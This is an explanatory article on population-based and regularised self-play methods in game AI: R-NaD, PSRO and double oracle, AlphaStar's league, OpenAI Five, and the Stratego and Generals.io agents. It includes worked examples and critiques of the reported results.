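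Suppose the reference sends each fleet a third of the time and η is 10 points. Two learners training against each other then settle on 22% Attack, 46% Guard and 32% Light. They can play this latest policy without any history, but it isn't the equilibrium. An opponent who always sends Guard beats it by 2.8 points on average. A weaker penalty would reduce this error but slow convergence. According to *The Harder Path* (2026), the penalty adds exploitability at most proportional to its strength.

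Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, remove the error by updating the reference. Their method, regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), trains until the policy settles, makes that policy the new reference, and repeats. They prove that in simple one-move games the sequence of settled policies converges to an equilibrium. For the fleets, a second round gives 13% Attack, 52% Guard and 34% Light, with an exploitability of 0.9 points. A third gives 9%, 52% and 40%, and exploitability rises to 1.3 points, so it can increase between rounds even though the sequence eventually converges.

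R-NaD is the core of DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego. R-NaD doesn't require finding the true best response, which is intractable in Stratego. But the trained network gives every legal move some probability, including blunders, so DeepMind had to add a separate step to remove the least likely moves.

When a game has several equilibria, the reference also determines which one the learner reaches. Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, tested this on five small games whose equilibria are known exactly. When the reference started at a chosen equilibrium and was then updated as usual, the policy reached that equilibrium with an average error of 0.007 in the probability being steered. A fixed reference that was not an equilibrium left the policy with an exploitability of 0.08 to 0.25. When the steps were too large,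 training on some of the games failed to converge or reached different equilibria on different runs. The equilibrium a regularised learner finds may therefore depend more on its reference than on the game.

### A reference that trails behind

*GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) uses the running average of the learner's own policy as the reference. In a simple matrix game, each update takes an ordinary learning step and then moves the result a small fraction of the way back towards the average. As the policy settles, the average approaches it and the pull shrinks to zero, which avoids the permanent error that a fixed reference leaves.

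Any moving reference can become stale and pull the policy back towards outdated play. A reference that is reset every 200 updates, as in R-NaD, is 100 updates old on average but nearly 200 just before each reset. A running average that replaces 1% of itself at each update always lags by about 100 updates. In the Coin Game, a two-player game on a grid, Savcı counted a run as collapsed if a newly trained opponent could make a profit against the final policy. With these two settings, 10 of 40 runs collapsed under the periodic reset and none of 40 under the running average. Shortening the reset period to 100 updates also prevented collapse, and over all the settings tried, the two methods failed about equally often (32% and 25%). The running average is therefore easier to set up, but it has no clear advantage in strength once both methods are well tuned.

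Savcı then compared five methods on four board games. The figures below are win rates, averaged over eight runs, for a new opponent trained against each frozen policy, so lower is better. The fictitious version trains against an average opponent without a penalty.

| Game | GARIP | R-NaD | Fixed reference | Plain self-play | Fictitious self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 43% | 44% | 76% | 79% | 86% |
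| Othello | 55% | 67% | 92% | 94% | 86% |
| Animal Shogi | 43% | 52% | 87% | 25% | 58% |
| Hex (11×11) | 92% | 89% | 96% | 93% | 96% |

In Connect Four, plain self-play stayed easy to exploit throughout training, while the new opponent won less than 50% of its games against agents trained with either moving reference. The result reversed in Animal Shogi, a small relative of Japanese chess played on a three-by-four board, where the penalty only hindered the learner. The new opponent's win rate against plain self-play fell from 52% to 35% to 28% as training went on, and the plain agent beat the GARIP agent in 59% of their games. None of the methods learned to play Hex robustly.

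Savcı concludes that a moving reference helps only in games where plain self-play cycles. That fits the results, but Animal Shogi is the only game in the comparison where self-play improved steadily. A flat exploitability curve, as in Connect Four, doesn't prove that self-play is cycling. Proving that would require a table of results between saved copies, like those Hernandez and colleagues made for repeated rock-paper-scissors. The trained opponents had only 400 updates to find a weakness, so all these win rates are lower bounds.

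The poor results for a fixed reference are hard to reconcile with a much larger comparison. Rudolph and colleagues did over 7,000 training runs on five hidden-information games small enough for them to calculate exploitability exactly. Neural fictitious self-play, PSRO and R-NaD all failed to outperform ordinary policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly towards actions that earn more reward. The policy-gradient methods also limit the size of each update and reward randomness, which works much like a penalty towards a uniform reference. Good settings for hidden-information games reward randomness more than is usual when there is no opponent. Since Rudolph and colleagues tried 350 combinations of settings, tuning may account for much of the disagreement, and some apparent failures of plain self-play may be due to rewarding randomness too little.

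### Drones that chase and drones that race

Two projects from 2026 tested opponent pools on small quadrotor drones. In *AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a pursuer tries to keep an evader within three metres and inside a 60-degree field of view, in an arena six metres square. Both drones learn. The paper compares plain self-play, a uniform pool and a prioritised pool that used the 1 − x rule with 10% of the draws shared equally. Each role received the same amount of experience under all three methods, and the team trained each version twice.

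Plain self-play performed best on average in both roles when the learned policies played one another, but it still showed clear signs of forgetting. After 10,000 updates, the pursuer in one run kept that run's evader in view 73% of the time. By the end of training, it kept the same saved evader in view only 54% of the time. In the second run the figure fell from 71% to 43%. Plain self-play also produced the weakest evaders against a simple scripted pursuer, which kept them in view 12.3% of the time, compared with 6.1% for evaders from the uniform pool and 5.3% for those from the prioritised pool.

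The ranking therefore depends on the test opponents. The headline average weights the three groups of learned policies equally. Two training runs per method are too few to separate small differences. Prioritised pursuers did better than uniform ones against all three groups, but the order of the evaders changed with the pursuer they faced. Plain self-play may have averaged well because all methods had equal experience, and those with pools used part of it on opponents that current policies no longer resemble.

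Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, added opponents from outside the learner's own history. Their agent races against three opponents. In 75% of cases, these are saved copies of itself, with the k-th copy drawn in proportion to k^0.9. By the end of training there are about 55 copies, so the newest is about 37 times as likely to be drawn as the oldest. In the other 25%, the opponents come from a fixed set of 20 policies. Four of these learned to fly alone and ignore other drones, and sixteen came from groups of four agents that had trained together. The team calls this league-play, though the 20 outside policies are not trained further, unlike the members of AlphaStar's league.

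The researchers compared the training methods in 64,000 simulated four-drone races. Policies trained alone were the fastest, averaging 4.93 seconds per lap, but they crashed in most races. Training against old copies alone gave about 80% race completion and laps of 5.06 seconds. Adding the fixed set of outside opponents gave the highest completion rate, with laps of 4.96 seconds. When each policy raced against copies of itself, both pool methods completed about 90% of the course with four drones. As more drones joined, completion fell less for the method with outside opponents, which still completed 56% of the course with eight.

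Agents that had trained together in a group of four avoided one another almost perfectly. When copies of one of them raced together, completion dropped to about 60%, because that agent had learned to adapt to three particular partners. An agent's past copies can also provide a narrow range of opponents, because they tend to share its style.

Training took about 27 hours on one graphics card, not including the time needed to produce the 20 outsiders. The test also somewhat favoured the mixed pool, because the field included solo and group-trained policies, the same kinds the agent had met in training. Robinson's theorem does not apply, because a four-drone race isn't a two-player zero-sum game, and avoiding a crash benefits both drones. When only first place counted, the reckless solo policies still won most often.

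## How can a population of strategies be built one best response at a time?

Fictitious play needs hundreds of rounds on the three fleets because it can correct the proportions only by choosing the same fleets repeatedly. The double oracle method calculates the proportions directly. It keeps a small set of strategies, solves the game as if no others existed, and then looks outside the set for a strategy that beats the solution.

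An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best response, and the method uses one for each player. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, devised it for a robot that has to cross a room while staying out of sight of hidden sensors. Nobody could list all the robot's possible paths, but for any given mixture of sensor positions, a standard route-finding algorithm quickly returns the best one. The method works as follows:

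1. Fill in the payoff matrix for the strategies found so far.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of this small game.
3. For each player, search the full game for a best response to the opponent's side of that equilibrium.
4. Add any new best responses to the set and return to step 1.
5. Stop when neither player's best response gains anything.

If the population starts with only Attack, the three-fleet game takes three rounds. Each round needs only one search because both commanders choose from the same fleets.

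| Fleets in the set | Equilibrium of the small game | Best response | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attack every time | Guard | 20 |
| Attack, Guard | Guard every time | Light | 5 |
| Attack, Guard, Light | 1/8 Attack, 3/8 Guard, 1/2 Light | none is better | 0 |

The last row shows the exact equilibrium. Each round also bounds the value of the full game. In the second row, no opponent can win more than 5 points against Guard, so the value lies between −5 and +5. If finding an exact solution would take too long, one can stop once this range is narrow enough.

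In a game with finitely many strategies, the method always reaches an equilibrium, because each round either adds a strategy or ends the search. It may have to add every strategy first, as it does with the fleets. It saves time when the equilibrium uses only a few of the available strategies. McMahan and colleagues needed between 14 and 47 rounds on seven versions of the robot problem. On a map of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, the double oracle method took 18.3 seconds, while solving the whole game at once took 8,713, partly because the standard solver ran short of memory. On the smallest map, the times were 1.9 and 56.8 seconds.

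### One loop, several methods

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the loop to learned policies and called the result policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. A survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Policy Space Response Oracles*, lists three changes: payoffs come from simulated matches, reinforcement learning or another search method finds an approximate best response, and the mixture of opponents no longer has to be a Nash equilibrium.

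While a new policy trains, the others stay frozen, and the program draws one of them from the mixture as the opponent before each match. The opponents don't change as the new policy learns, so it faces a fixed problem that ordinary reinforcement learning can handle.

The rule for choosing the mixture determines which method the loop becomes:

| Opponents for the new policy | Resulting method | Result on the three fleets |
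|---|---|---|
| Only the latest policy | Plain self-play | Attack, Guard, Light, Attack and so on, without end |
| All earlier policies equally, counting repeats | Fictitious play | Average still exploitable by 0.47 points after 321 rounds |
| Nash equilibrium of the payoff matrix | Double oracle | Exact equilibrium after adding two fleets |

Fictitious play ignores payoffs when it weights opponents. Lanctot and colleagues point out that it can concentrate the mixture on particular policies only by producing the same best responses repeatedly. The double oracle method needs fewer policies but requires measuring how they perform against one another.

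In the second round on the fleets, the equilibrium gives Attack no weight, so the next policy trains only against Guard and may learn nothing about fighting Attack. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every policy a minimum share of the matches. But if Attack gets more than an eighth of the matches, Guard does better against the mixture than Light does, and the loop returns Guard again instead of finding Light.

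In Leduc poker, PSRO's exploitability fell faster at first than that of neural fictitious self-play, but then levelled off and ended higher. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that this is because PSRO draws one whole policy before the game, while neural fictitious self-play learns an average for every decision, including those late in a hand. PSRO was better at exploiting mistakes, though, and won more against a set of fixed, weaker opponents.

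The convergence guarantee applies to two-player zero-sum games. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes that it does not hold for other games, so a battle among three independent navies would need a different solution concept.

### When training misses the best response

The quality of a learned best response depends on its training. If the learner never discovers Light, the loop stops too early, at Guard, and reports an equilibrium. In their survey, Bighashdel and colleagues call a result a "resource-bounded" equilibrium when nobody has beaten it with the computing power available.

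The guarantee still holds with approximate training if each search has some chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists, and failed searches are repeated. In a large game, few projects have the resources to keep repeating them. A failed search may mean that the population is close to equilibrium or that the learner needed more matches, and the payoff matrix isn't enough to tell which.

Each new policy may also have to relearn basic skills such as moving and aiming. In games where the players have different roles, each role needs its own best response. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, collect one set of matches among the current policies and train every player's response from it. But those matches contain only the moves that current policies make, so they may provide little information about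 a new tactic. Adding variation to the recorded play gave the best balance of efficiency and accuracy in their tests. Using the shared matches but occasionally training each player's response separately came close to the accuracy of standard PSRO with far fewer matches.

### The cost of the payoff matrix

Each new policy also has to play the old ones. With N players, M policies for each player and K matches per combination, the last round of additions requires

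[M^N − (M − 1)^N] × K matches.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Simulation-Free PSRO* with four players, ten policies each and 1,000 matches per combination of policies. Filling in the new entries of the payoff matrix takes about 3.4 million matches, while training one best response takes roughly 10,000. They conclude that filling in the matrix takes more computation than any other part of PSRO.

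The number of matches in that example depends heavily on having four players. For two players, the same formula gives (100 − 81) × 1,000 = 19,000 matches. If both sides choose from the same policies, as the fleet commanders do, each result fills two cells, and the new policy needs only nine pairings, or 9,000 matches. Training a best response in a detailed combat simulator may also take far more than 10,000 matches. Filling the matrix is likely to take most of the computation in small games with many players, while training is likely to take most of it in complex two-player games.

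Using fewer matches makes the matrix less accurate. Even with 1,000 matches, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 1.6 percentage points. Errors of that size can change the equilibrium when many policies are closely matched.

Liu and colleagues avoid the extra matches by recording results while each best response trains. These results are rough because the learner is still improving, but they are good enough to identify weak policies. The method keeps at most 30 policies. When it reaches that limit, it sorts them into skill groups, as Czarnecki and colleagues did for the spinning top, and removes the policy with the least weight in the last group. Removing the policy with the lowest average score instead could discard a useful specialist, such as Light.

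Standard PSRO took 2.58 times as long as this method in Leduc poker and 1.81 times as long in two-player Goofspiel, a game in which players secretly bid cards for prizes. With three players the factor was 6.23, which fits the formula's prediction that the savings grow with the number of players. The method was also less exploitable than standard PSRO in both two-player games. However, without an accurate matrix it has no exact way to choose its final mixture. Liu and colleagues calculated equilibrium mixtures for all the methods they compared, so a user who skips the extra matches this requires may get a more exploitable mixture than the published results suggest.

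A window that is too small can bring the cycling back. Suppose it holds two fleets and drops whichever one the equilibrium doesn't use. If it starts with Attack and Guard, the equilibrium is Guard, so Light replaces Attack. The equilibrium is now Light, so Attack replaces Guard. Guard then replaces Light, and the cycle starts again. Liu and colleagues claim to prove that removing only unused policies always leads to convergence, but the fleets are a counterexample. In the proof, they measure progress by the sum of the players' winnings, which is always zero in a zero-sum game. In their experiments, a window of 30 worked much better than one of 5, but the right size for a larger game is unknown.

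### Why exploitability can rise between rounds

In the fleet game, if the population starts with Attack, exploitability falls each round, from 20 to 5 to 0. If it starts with Guard, exploitability first rises from 5 to 15. Light is the best response to Guard and beats it, so the equilibrium of the two-fleet game is to send Light every time, even though an opponent from outside the population can exploit Light more than Guard.

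Large projects usually stop before the loop converges. According to *Self-Play PSRO* (2022), exploitability may rise by any amount before then. The survey describes a worst case in which it rises every round until the last.

McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, change how the loop chooses its mixture. Each player is still limited to its own population, but the opponent may use any strategy in the full game. The player chooses the mixture that loses least to the best such opponent. For Guard and Light, that is 37.5% Guard and 62.5% Light:

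- Against this mixture, Attack averages −20 × 0.375 + 15 × 0.625 = 1.875.
- Light averages 5 × 0.375 = 1.875.
- Guard averages −5 × 0.625 = −3.125.

No opponent can win more than 1.875 points on average, compared with 15 for the ordinary double oracle mixture.

| Fleets in the set | Exploitability, double oracle | Exploitability, best available mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | 5 | 5 |
| Guard, Light | 15 | 1.875 |
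| Guard, Light, Attack | 0 | 0 |

The right-hand column can never rise, because a larger population still contains every mixture that was possible before. So adding Light didn't make the population worse. The ordinary method chose a bad mixture from it because it didn't take Attack into account.

The full game is too large to solve this way when the policies are neural networks. The practical version trains one opponent against the mixture while gradually shifting the mixture towards the policies that do best against that opponent. The guarantee no longer holds, because the opponent may not be a true best response. McAleer and colleagues still reached far lower exploitability than the standard methods in tests on Leduc poker and random matrix games.

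### How large the population may have to grow

*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) describes a game in which the loop is extremely slow. Two players each choose a whole number below some limit. The larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. The best strategy is to choose the highest number allowed. But the best response to any population is the number just above its highest, so the loop climbs one number at a time.

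If the players choose their numbers one binary digit at a time, a game with 20 digits has only a few dozen situations but more than a million strategies. From a random start, the loop needs at least 350,000 rounds on average. No strategies in this game beat each other in a circle, since a larger number always beats a smaller one. The loop is slow because the game rewards the smallest possible improvement. Zhang and Sandholm also report that in practice the double oracle method usually reaches strong play within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in very large games.

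Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, prove a more general result about rules that choose their mixture using only the payoffs among the current policies. For any such rule and every number N, there is a game with N strategies in which the rule either never reaches equilibrium or has to add all N strategies first. Other rules can solve some of these games in a few rounds, but only by using information about strategies outside the population.

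A best response can be a poor addition to a population. If the population contains only the Light fleet, the best response is Attack, but the best mixture of Light and Attack still loses 7.5 points to its strongest opponent. Adding Guard instead would reduce that loss to 1.875 points, even though Guard loses to Light.

Global PSRO, the team's proposed method, therefore compares several possible additions before choosing one. It draws a range of mixtures from the current population and trains a response to each, using one neural network that takes the mixture as input. For each response, it then estimates how exploitable the best mixture would be if that response joined the population. It adds the response with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent it trained to make that estimate. All the candidates are still best responses to mixtures of existing policies, so starting from Light alone,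 Global PSRO would also choose Attack first. A larger population offers more mixtures and usually more candidates.

The largest test was Goofspiel with 13 cards. Every method had a total of 153.6 million steps of play, including those Global PSRO used to compare candidates. At the end, the estimated exploitability of the best available mixture was 0.046 for Global PSRO, 0.193 for PSRO with a Nash equilibrium and 0.191 for Anytime PSRO. The best of the other methods, which also shares one network among its policies, reached 0.132. At the first checkpoint, that method was ahead with 0.244, compared with 0.305 for Global PSRO, so the benefit of comparing candidates took some time to appear.

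The figures are averages over four runs and are estimates that depend on trained opponents. In Kuhn poker, ordinary PSRO did slightly better, probably because its population soon covers most of such a small game. When Zhang and colleagues picked among the candidates at random, most of the advantage disappeared, so training more varied responses was not enough on its own.

### Training several policies at once

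The basic loop is sequential because each policy trains against the previous ones. Lanctot and colleagues also proposed a parallel version with a fixed number of levels. Policies at all levels train at the same time, each against a mixture of the policies below it. The lower policies keep changing, so the result only approximates PSRO.

"A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning" tested this method in laser tag, where two agents with a limited view score by hitting each other with beams. Agents that learned together without a population collected 34% to 72% less reward, depending on the map, when they met agents from a separate training run. Much of their apparent skill had depended on familiar opponents. Agents trained with ten levels of best responses lost only 6% to 15%.

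Parallel training divides the available computing power, which can slow each policy's progress. *Efficient Parallel Design for Self-Play in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2025) addresses this with the Mixed Hierarchical Oracle. When a higher-level policy plays a lower-level one that is still training, both learn from the match, whereas an earlier parallel version of PSRO discarded the lower-level policy's experience. Each new policy starts training from a weighted average of existing networks. The method also encourages higher-level policies to explore more.

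The test environment was MiniStar, a small combat simulator based on StarCraft II. It leaves out the full game's economy and long-term planning, so agents only control units in a skirmish. The benchmark it extends provides a scripted opponent, but MiniStar lets learning agents command both sides. Each battle had five units a side, with a random mix of three unit types and random starting positions. The researchers tested the three StarCraft races separately and trained each method for 20 million steps.

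The Mixed Hierarchical Oracle had better overall results than plain self-play, PSRO and two parallel versions of PSRO for all three races. An older parallel method learned more slowly than ordinary PSRO at the start, as expected when several learners share the same computing power. Letting both policies learn from each match sped up this early stage. The Mixed Hierarchical Oracle also had the lowest exploitability on a fixed payoff matrix of 888 StarCraft policies.

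The MiniStar results are weaker evidence about exploitability because the trained agents played only each other and the built-in program, and no new opponent was trained to exploit the final policies. The Mixed Hierarchical Oracle weights its opponents as fictitious play does and ends with a single policy rather than an equilibrium mixture, so its success doesn't show that solving for a Nash equilibrium helps in combat. Terrain has little effect in the current MiniStar scenarios, and MiniStar's developers say this may limit the variety of strategies agents can discover.

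## What have populations added in StarCraft and other strategy games?

The full game of StarCraft II adds an economy, scouting and long-term planning to skirmishes like those in MiniStar. DeepMind trained twelve agents together as a population to create AlphaStar, which reached the game's highest league of human players in 2019. Since then, single agents trained against themselves have beaten the best human players of two other strategy games with hidden information, Stratego and Generals.io. Strong play therefore doesn't always require a population, and AlphaStar's own experiments suggest that its population contributed less than data from human games did.

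### Learning from human games

A StarCraft player chooses one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy all the opponent's buildings. Players see only the areas near their own units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) estimates that AlphaStar has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a game takes thousands of steps.

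An agent rarely discovers a new strategy by trial and error in a game as large as StarCraft. Suppose it has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training steers it back to ground units before it learns to use aircraft well.

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate human players. A network learned to predict players' actions from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, and then from 16,000 games won by much stronger players. DeepMind also gave the network a summary of each player's strategy, including the first 20 units and buildings, so that it could imitate many styles. Imitation alone put the agents above 84% of ranked human players.

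Human games also shaped AlphaStar's later reinforcement learning. The training objective penalised AlphaStar for moving away from the policy it had learned by imitating human players, which is regularisation with a fixed reference. In some games, the main agents earned extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human recording.

### Main agents and exploiters

Twelve agents trained at once, four for each race. Frozen copies of them regularly joined the league as permanent players, and by the end it held almost 900. Vinyals and colleagues gave the agents three roles:

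| Role | Number | Opponents | Return to the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% current main agents; 50% all saved players, favouring the hardest; 15% past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, with some games against their older copies while it wins less than 20% | Each time a copy joins the league |
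| League exploiter | 6 | All saved players, favouring the hardest | 25% chance each time a copy joins |

DeepMind (2019) compares exploiters to practice partners, who help a friend improve by exposing flaws instead of trying to beat everyone. In the three-fleet game, an exploiter facing a main agent that always sends Guard would learn to send Light. Attack beats Light, but the exploiter only has to reveal the weakness in Guard. A frozen copy of the exploiter then stays in the league, so the main agent has to keep facing Light.

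A copy of a main exploiter joins the league when the exploiter beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or when its time runs out. The exploiter then starts again from the imitation policy, which lets it look for a different weakness instead of refining its attack on the last one. Because the imitation policy was trained on human games, some of the league's variety comes from those games rather than from how the agents are matched.

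Each of the twelve agents trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's TPU chips. The final main agents then played anonymously on the public ladder and, with all three races, ranked above 99.8% of active players. Vinyals and colleagues point out that these anonymous games don't measure how well AlphaStar would do against people who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses.

### What each part contributed

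DeepMind also trained smaller versions of AlphaStar with individual parts removed or changed. These are controlled comparisons, but they were limited to one map, Protoss against Protoss, and at most 10 billion training steps. On the Elo scale, a bot that never acts is rated 0, the game's "very easy" bot is rated 418, and its "elite" bot is rated 603.

| League | Elo of the main agent | Score of the whole league |
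|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

The last column shows results from matches between whole leagues, in which each side plays the equilibrium mixture of its members. A high score means a league can exploit the others without being easy to exploit itself. Exploiters improved both measures.

There are two reasons to be careful with the 284-point Elo gain. First, the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full training run, so agents that had trained with league exploiters had already met similar play. Second, exploiters made up nine of the twelve agents in the full run and used three quarters of the training hardware, and the ablations don't show how well the main agents would have played with that hardware instead.

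A second set of experiments used only main agents and varied their opponents. The last column shows the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Worst win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current agent only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current agent, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

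Adding past versions of the agent as opponents in plain self-play greatly reduced forgetting but raised Elo by only 21 points. Training only against past versions produced a much weaker agent, probably because it played too few games against opponents at its own level.

Human data made a much larger difference. An agent trained without it reached an Elo of 149, below the "very easy" bot. Starting from the imitation policy raised this to 1,020, little better than the 936 that imitation achieved without reinforcement learning. Adding the penalty for moving away from human play raised it to 1,400, and adding the strategy summaries raised it to 1,540.

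These ablations were much shorter than the full run, in which each agent processed about 50,000 steps a second, according to Vinyals and colleagues. Over 44 days that comes to roughly 190 billion steps per agent, or 19 times the limit in the ablations. With more training, the agent without human data might have caught up, and the benefit of exploiters might have grown or shrunk.

### Where the circles were

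Vinyals and colleagues also looked for rock-paper-scissors cycles among the saved players, counting only those in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3,000,000 cycles that included an exploiter and about 200 of only main agents. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

The 900 players make about 121 million possible groups of three, so roughly 2.5% of the groups formed a circle. There were fewer main agents than exploiters, which explains part of the difference between the two counts. But exploiters also train only briefly, to beat particular opponents, and their training doesn't require them to play well against anyone else. Much of the non-transitivity in the league may therefore come from the training method. This fits the spinning-top account, with the exploiters in the wide middle and the main agents nearer the tip.

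AlphaStar could make at most 22 actions in five seconds, a limit meant to keep the contest fair to humans. Doubling the limit lowered its Elo from 1,540 to 1,411. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agent may have spent its training on fine control of units instead of learning varied strategies.

Copying AlphaStar's league does not guarantee variety. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt with one main agent, two exploiters of each kind, and a small fraction of the computing power. The system generated experience at 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate and learned from it at 1/30. The agents improved steadily, but after five days the whole league still used a narrow range of strategies. The developers attributed this partly to their choice of match-up, Zerg against Zerg.

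Later work tried to improve the exploiters. Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, gave each exploiter an explicit goal, and report that these exploiters were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) aims to train exploiters with less data.

### Copying the winners in Capture the Flag

A year before AlphaStar, DeepMind used a population for Capture the Flag, in which two teams try to take each other's flag in the shooting game *Quake III Arena*. A different difficulty in this game is that it is hard to tell from the final win or loss which of thousands of actions helped.

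In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg and colleagues (2018) gave each agent its own internal reward, which it could earn during the game. Reinforcement learning trained the agent to maximise this reward, while population-based training in the narrow sense adjusted the reward itself, along with the other settings it copies and mutates. The 2017 version of this method, also by Jaderberg and colleagues, compares each agent with the others when that agent is ready, for example after a minimum number of steps, so the agents don't have to wait for one another and no central program has to coordinate them.

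If one agent values capturing a flag far more than hitting an opponent, and wins more often as a result, other agents will copy its preference and network. Small changes to the copied preferences then show whether a stronger or weaker one works better.

The trained agents saw only the screen and the game score, yet they had higher win rates than strong human players, both as opponents and as teammates. The population provided other players to train with and tuned the settings, so these results don't show how much each role contributed.

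Copying the agents that are currently ahead can also hurt later performance. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) explains that a good schedule often keeps the learning rate (the size of each correction to the network) high for much of training. Lowering it early can bring a quick gain, so population-based training tends to copy agents with a low rate, and the population may end up weaker than one network trained with a well-chosen schedule.

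### OpenAI Five trained mostly against itself

OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes training it without human games. The current agent played itself in 80% of games and past versions in the other 20%, to prevent forgetting, which the paper calls "strategy collapse".

Each past version had a quality score that determined how often it appeared as an opponent. A new version entered the pool with the highest score of any member. Its score fell when the current agent beat it and stayed the same when the past version won, so versions that no longer posed a challenge appeared less often.

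OpenAI Five beat a professional team and 99.4% of the people who played it online. It had no exploiters, but unlike AlphaStar it had simplified rules, a restricted choice of heroes and scripted code for some decisions, according to Vinyals and colleagues. OpenAI's designers also put human knowledge into the training by writing rewards for intermediate achievements. JueWu, a program for the similar game *Honor of Kings*, used plain self-play without past versions of itself as opponents, according to *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

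### One policy can hold many strategies

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board and then tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. Anyone who always used the same arrangement would soon lose to an opponent who had learned it, so strong play requires a lot of randomness.

That doesn't necessarily require a population. The equilibrium lottery over the three fleets is a single policy, and a neural network can also give each option a probability, as long as training doesn't concentrate the probability on one option.

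DeepMind trained its Stratego program, DeepNash, as a single policy, using the moving reference described earlier. DeepMind (2022) announced that DeepNash had reached the all-time top three on the Gravon website. It won 42 of 50 games there, but most of the best human players had moved elsewhere, and Gravon's final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, but it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

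Its successor, Ataraxos, is clearly superhuman. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, report 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer played the 20 games over three weeks, earned money for each win or draw, and knew that the program would not adapt to him. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games and lost 2. The paper was first published as *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*.

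Ataraxos also learns by playing its current self. Early in training, a strong penalty keeps its choices random while the policy changes in large steps. Later, both the penalty and the steps shrink. Sokota and colleagues found that reducing the penalty too slowly left the agent weak. When they reduced it too quickly, the agent improved quickly at first, but then lost its randomness, stopped improving and often became easy to exploit.

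A separate network learns to arrange the pieces and generates a new arrangement for each game. It surrounds the flag with bombs about two thirds of the time. Experienced players thought its arrangements were less predictable than human ones.

Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, while Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million. Ataraxos played about 160 million training games and DeepNash about 5.5 billion. The two programs have never played each other because, according to DeepMind, DeepNash's code no longer works.

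Ataraxos also searches before each move. It predicts what the hidden pieces are, plays out possible continuations and adjusts its choice, which adds about 120 Elo points in Stratego. But in Barrage, a version with eight pieces a side, the network won 50-game series against three of the world's top four players without search.

### The Generals.io agent

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players expand across a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Each player has a base, called a general, and loses if the opponent captures it. Players see only their own cells and the neighbouring ones, plus a scoreboard of each side's total land and army.

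Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Generals.io agent without a population. The latest version of a single network played both sides and learned from the moves of both. Its only reward was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. A bonus for randomness discouraged the network from settling too early on a narrow strategy, and a limit on each update kept its policy from changing too abruptly.

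Untrained agents moving at random almost never find the enemy general on a full-size map, so training started with the two generals 2 to 6 cells apart. Once the agent won at least 60% of its games against a random player, the distance increased, and after five stages it reached 17 to 28 cells. The agent also learned from only the quarter of its moves whose results differed most from its predictions, which allowed twice as many rounds of training in the same time.

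The final agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors. Straka's project page, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, gives the total as 260 billion time steps. The settings in the paper imply a smaller total of roughly 80 billion decisions for both players together, from 38,000 rounds of about 2.1 million decisions each.

The agent then played on the public ladder from 8 April to 8 June 2026, with no further training. It was first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games (82.5%). Against humans rated 100 or more, the very top of the ladder, it won 69.6% of its games. The team also recalculated everyone's ratings from 173,776 games, using six combinations of formula and settings. The agent came first in all six, with more than 95% confidence in five.

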